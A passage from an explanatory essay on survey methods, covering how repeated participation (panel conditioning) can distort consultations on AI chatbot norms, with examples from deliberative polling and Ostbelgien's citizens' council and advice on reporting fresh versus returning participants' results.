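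A sudden change is also easier to recognise than a steady one. The uncertainty Okubo identifies could add the same amount to the estimated true change in every round. The public might have moved by 0, 0 and 5 points, or by 4, 4 and 9, but either way the last change is five points larger than the others. This holds if the institute recruits every round and the intrusion affects new and returning participants equally. If people who had already spent months thinking about AI agents reacted more strongly to the news, the conditioning effect would have changed too, and the institute would overestimate the shift in public opinion.

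A less obvious error can arise when people experience the event at different times. Suppose the institute studies employees who are about to get an AI agent at work, and recruits each of them three rounds before their start date. Everyone gets the agent in their fourth round, but on different dates. In an event study, a standard analysis, the researcher lines people up by the number of rounds before or after they got the agent. She removes fixed differences between people and changes shared by everyone in the same round, then measures the results against two reference rounds.

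Okubo shows that a conditioning effect that changes at a steady rate does no harm in such a study, because the method removes any straight-line trend, but an effect that slows down is a problem. Suppose the effects are again 0, 4, 6 and 6 points, and the researcher uses people's second and third rounds as the reference. A straight line through those two rounds gives 2 points in the first round and 8 in the fourth, where the actual effects are 0 and 6, so the results for both rounds are 2 points too low. Agreement would then seem to have been rising before people got the agent, and if the agent raised it by 5 points, the researcher would find an increase of only 3.

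Adjusting for time in panel can't remove this error, because everyone gets the agent in the same round of their participation. The researcher needs an estimate of the conditioning effect from another source, or she can recruit people at different intervals before they get the agent. Varying the intervals can let her estimate the effects of conditioning and the agent separately, though it doesn't remove the error by itself. She could also compare people with and without an agent who joined in the same round. Conditioning cancels out of that comparison if it affects both groups equally.

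Okubo's result doesn't apply directly to the Hugging Face intrusion, because the news came out at the same time for everyone, whether they joined the panel in March or July. The false trend in the March group arises more simply, because taking part in earlier rounds was already changing its members' answers.

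## Using and reporting answers from returning participants

After estimating the conditioning effect, an organiser still has to decide how to use the returning participants' answers. Suppose people who took part in January agree more in March because they have since thought hard about chatbots and moral questions. Some researchers would treat the increase as an error, while others would call it the consultation's most useful result.

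### Whether a changed answer is a worse one

Amaya and colleagues call conditioning harmful when a survey changes what people think or do. In their example, a panel member has never heard of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. After Pew asks whether she approves of how Pelosi does the job, the panel member reads about Pelosi and forms an opinion. This is arguably harmful because a sample is useful only if it represents people who weren't surveyed. More than 10% of American adults said they had never heard of Pelosi, and this panel member no longer represents them.

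The same researchers call conditioning beneficial when it makes people's reports more accurate, for instance because they have come to trust the organisation. In AI consultations, this argument applies mainly to sensitive questions, such as whether a person relies on a chatbot for company. For opinions, the cognitive stimulus account is a better argument that conditioning can be beneficial. If a participant made up her January answer on the spot, her March answer may be the first to measure an opinion she actually holds.

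James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, wants opinions to change. He devised deliberative polling, the method behind Meta's Community Forums. A random sample of the public answers the same questionnaire before and after reading briefing materials, discussing the issues in moderated small groups and questioning experts who disagree with one another. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, argue that the final answers show what the public would think if it had engaged with the competing arguments, and that policymakers can take them as a recommendation.

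The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) makes a similar claim for Global Dialogues. In its review of 2025, CIP says that, unlike conventional polls, they aim for "considered judgments", which people reach after weighing trade-offs and hearing others disagree. By Fishkin's standard or CIP's, reading about Pelosi made the panel member's answer more valuable.

### Opinions after a weekend of discussion

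Fishkin and his team tested how long such changes last in an experiment called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. A control group of 844 did not attend but answered essentially the same questionnaires over the same period.

Republicans and Democrats began at opposite extremes on 26 of the 47 policy proposals. Over the weekend, the parties' average positions moved closer together on 20 of the 26. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points, including those among Republicans on the toughest immigration measures. The control group hardly changed, so answering the questionnaire twice probably had little effect on these opinions. This is weaker evidence for questions about AI norms, because most people have had years to make up their minds about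 immigration and less time to do so about AI.

The researchers combined each person's answers to the 26 proposals into a score from most liberal to most conservative. Ten months later, participants' scores had moved much of the way back toward their starting point. The remaining difference was significant, but it appeared to vanish once the researchers allowed for the control group's movement over the same period. Without a control group, they could easily have reported a lasting effect on policy views.

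Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't undermine a consultation. People forget what they heard and go back to their usual friends and news sources, but the advice they gave when the arguments were fresh may still have been good. A jury's verdict likewise stands after the jurors forget the evidence. This is a persuasive defence of acting on the advice, but it doesn't justify a developer claiming a year later that the participants still hold those views, let alone that the public does.

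Other effects did last. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Participants were following the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They had also become better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress. They had not improved at this by the end of the weekend, so they probably learned it afterwards. The researchers found no sign that dropouts had made the groups less comparable, although people willing to travel to Dallas may have differed from the control group in ways the checks missed.

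If AI consultations have similar effects, a returning participant's opinion could go back to where it started while she still follows AI news more closely than she otherwise would. She might then react more strongly than the public to the next chatbot scandal. The conditioning effect could be close to zero in one round and substantial in the next, so an organiser should keep checking for it even after a round that shows little effect.

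### What a considered answer can justify

Amaya and colleagues' concern about representation limits what an organiser can say about the public. If 50% of people who have never been asked think chatbots should keep their moral opinions to themselves, and 60% of returning participants do, the organiser cannot truthfully say that public support has reached 60%, even if the returning participants have good reasons for their view.

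A developer may still have good reason to give returning participants' answers more weight. Many fresh participants have never considered the question, and an accurate measure of first reactions may be a poor basis for a rule that affects millions of conversations. But a developer that prefers the considered view is relying more on people's reasons than on how many people agree, so it should publish those reasons. The institute can also test them by showing a random half of the next fresh participants the arguments that returning participants gave most often on each side. If agreement is about 60% in that half and 50% in the other, the arguments are probably persuasive on their own. If agreement is 50% in both halves, the change in returning participants' views may need more time to develop, or it may have come from something other than the arguments.

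Defenders of deliberative polling can point to safeguards that a returning participant in an AI consultation may not have had. At America in One Room, an advisory committee with differing views checked the briefing materials for balance, and everyone attended the same programme. A participant in the institute's consultation might have read a careful article about chatbots, an angry post, or nothing between January and March.

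The length of the discussion also matters. A Global Dialogues session takes 15 to 60 minutes, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's programme page, while the Dallas discussion lasted a whole weekend. The session itself should produce any considered judgement, so getting considered judgements doesn't depend on people returning. If some participants have had one session and others three, their average doesn't represent any particular amount of consideration. CIP's planned annual index instead aims to track public sentiment. Returning participants may give more considered judgements but distort that index.

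What people learn also depends on what the organiser shows or asks them. Participants in America in One Room moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects, so a different agenda could have produced a different overall shift. In Global Dialogues, AI companies, governments and other partners can add their own questions. If a partner asked in January about chatbots that manipulate voters, returning participants might be warier of opinionated chatbots in March than if the partner had asked about chatbots that comfort the bereaved. An institute can check for this effect by giving two random groups different but equally balanced materials. If the groups reach different conclusions, the institute shouldn't present either group's conclusions as what people think after reflection.

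Returning participants may repeat an answer to seem consistent or tick one to finish sooner, and neither makes the answer a better measurement. Before an organiser calls a changed answer considered, she needs some evidence that thinking caused the change. For example, someone who has thought about the general statement should be better at applying it. In a separate session, the institute could show both groups a conversation about euthanasia and ask them to choose between a response that gives an opinion and one that doesn't. If returning participants' answers to the general statement predict their choices better than fresh participants' answers do, it becomes more plausible that their answers are better measurements. Always ticking "agree" would not improve the prediction.

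### Before revising a norm

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to make its chatbot more reticent. In January, the institute consults 1,000 first-time participants, and 50% agree that an AI system should decline to give its own opinion on a contested moral question. In March, 500 of them return and 500 new people join. Agreement among all 1,000 is now 55.5%, with a margin of error of about three points, which looks like a clear majority.

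1. **Compare fresh participants across rounds.** In March, 51% of them agree, a rise of one point with a margin of about 5.4. There is no clear sign that public opinion has moved, although a rise of up to six points remains possible.
2. **Compare returning participants with fresh ones.** In March, 60% of the returning participants agree, nine points more than the fresh ones. The same people were two points ahead of the full sample in January, so about seven of the nine points are conditioning if that lead would have lasted.
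3. **Decide which estimate answers the question.** If the developer wants to say that the public prefers reticence, it needs the 51%, which doesn't establish a majority. If it wants the judgement of people who have had time to reflect, the 60% is relevant, but only with evidence that they did reflect.

The developer should write down which figure it will use before it sees any of them. Otherwise it may choose the one that supports the change it already wanted to make.

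The table lists the possible patterns. Fresh participants have "moved" if the new sample's answers differ from the last sample's, and returning participants have "moved" if their own answers have changed on average.

| Who moved | Ordinary explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | Public opinion changed, or the organiser changed the wording, order or translation | The two questionnaires, other surveys, and whether one group moved further |
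| Only returning participants | Conditioning, a change confined to the kind of people who return, or a real change too small to detect among fresh participants | The margin for fresh participants, "don't know" answers, and statements worded the opposite way |
| Only fresh participants | Returning participants repeated old answers, or recruitment brought in different people | Control items, recruitment records, and a new question on the same subject |
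| Neither group | Opinion is stable, people switched in both directions, or the samples are too small | The smallest change the round could detect, how many individuals switched, and results by region |

When answers from fresh and returning participants shift by about the same amount and the questionnaire hasn't changed, a real change in opinion is the most likely explanation. If the result rises by five points among fresh participants and by nine among returning ones, the developer should estimate the change in public opinion at five points and investigate the four-point difference.

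A change that appears only among returning participants may be real rather than a result of conditioning. Measuring the same people twice gives a more precise estimate of change, so a real shift can be detected in that group first. In the example, if one in five of the 500 returning participants changed their answer, the margin of error on their change would be about 3.9 points, compared with 5.4 for fresh participants. A real five-point rise could easily be significant in the returning group and not in the fresh one. If the decision can wait, another fresh sample would help distinguish a real shift from conditioning.

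If answers change only among fresh participants, asking both groups a new question can help explain why. Suppose a scandal over a chatbot's moral advice makes fresh participants favour reticence more, while returning participants' answers stay the same. The institute could ask both groups whether the company should restrict its chatbot, a question on which returning participants have no earlier answer to repeat. If the groups agree on this question but differ on the familiar statement, returning participants have probably been repeating their earlier answers. If the groups differ on both, they may contain different kinds of people.

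If neither group's average changes, the developer still needs to know whether the round could have detected a change large enough to affect its decision. It is also useful to check how individual returning participants' answers changed. If 60 of the 500 switched to "agree" and 60 switched away from it, the average would stay the same, but many people would be unsure. The developer might then prefer to let users choose how reticent the chatbot is instead of setting one strict rule.

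### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to drop returning participants from the headline figure. In the example, this raises the margin of error on the March result from 3.1 points to 4.4, and the institute has already paid for the answers it leaves out. It would do better to decide who may return before it starts recruiting, although it may then struggle to fill its places in a region with few platform members. Dropping returning participants also doesn't remove any effect of AI surveys that new participants have taken elsewhere.

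Reporting the groups separately costs less and keeps all the information. But readers can then quote whichever figure suits them, so the institute should say which is its headline figure and why.

Adjusting the returning participants' answers to keep the full sample may add nothing. If the institute subtracts seven points for conditioning and two for selection from their 60%, it gets 51%, the figure it already had from the fresh participants. The result is no more precise, because the institute used the fresh participants to calculate the correction. It can gain precision by using an effect estimated over several earlier rounds, but then it has to assume that the effect hasn't changed.

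A cap on the number of rounds prevents effects from building up over many consultations. It achieves little if most of the effect appears the first time people return, as the gain in consistency did in the British Household Panel. It also cuts short the record of how each person's views develop.

Longer gaps probably weaken conditioning, but they delay the developer's results and make people less likely to respond. They may also weaken its effect on opinions more than its effect on interest in the subject. Ten months after the weekend in Dallas, most of the change in participants' policy views had disappeared, but they were still more engaged in politics than the control group.

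Rotating the panel's membership can keep conditioning from distorting the trend, but the institute must pay for regular recruitment and still correct the level of agreement it reports.

### Rotation in a standing citizens' council

Some governments have rules for rotating people through a permanent consultation. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking Community of Belgium, set up a standing citizens' council by decree in 2019. Under the original rules, quoted in *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (El Herfi, Kies and Paulis, 2025), the council had 24 members, each serving 18 months, and replaced a third of them every six months.

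Ostbelgien has since amended the decree. Stephan Pesch reported for the regional broadcaster BRF that the parliament had tied the length of a council term to the citizens' assemblies that the council convenes. According to *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025), a third of the members change after each assembly, and there is now about one assembly a year. On that schedule, a member would serve for about three years, twice as long as under the original rules.

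The council resembles a rotating panel in which each entry group stays for three rounds, but it draws its members by lot from people who have already sat on an assembly, as Reuchamps explains in *Institutionalizing citizens' assemblies in Belgium*. This would be a serious flaw if the council's purpose were to estimate public opinion.

The council chooses the topics for the assemblies and follows up on their recommendations. Its representatives sit in on parliamentary committee meetings to see what politicians do with those recommendations. The assemblies write the recommendations, and a separate lottery chooses their members from all residents aged 16 or over. According to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, each assembly also decides how to word its question and which experts to hear.

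An institute could divide its work similarly. Returning participants could propose topics, point out confusing questions and check whether the developer kept its promises, since these tasks benefit from experience. New participants would provide the figures on public opinion. Experienced participants might still choose topics that matter less to everyone else, so the institute should also take suggestions from outside the group. It should also expect healthy turnover to take some time, as Velghe and colleagues report it did for the Ostbelgien council.

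### What to publish

A results page should include:

- how many participants were new, how many had returned, and how many the organiser couldn't classify
- whether people were allowed to return, and how the organiser identified those who did
- each group's results, with margins of error and "don't know" answers
- which result is the headline figure, and whether the organiser chose it in advance
- the share of earlier participants who returned, and any correction for those who didn't
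- what returning participants had previously read, discussed or been told about the results
- any change in wording, recruitment, payment or platform since the last round
- the estimated conditioning effect with its range and main assumption, or a statement that the organiser couldn't estimate it

For the invented March round, the paragraph under the headline could read:

> In March, the institute consulted 500 new participants and 500 who had also taken part in January. Among new participants, 51% (margin of error 4.4 points) agreed that an AI system should decline to give its own opinion on a contested moral question, and 14% didn't know. In January, when everyone was new, 50% agreed. This doesn't clearly show that public opinion changed, although a rise of up to six points is possible. Among returning participants, 60% agreed in March and 7% didn't know. The institute estimates that taking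 part in January raised this group's agreement by about seven points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13). The estimate assumes that they would otherwise have been two points ahead of the new participants in March, because they were two points ahead of the full sample in January. The institute doesn't know how much of the increase came from reflection. Before the round began, it chose the result for new participants as its headline figure. It identified returning participants by their platform accounts, so it may have missed people who use more than one.
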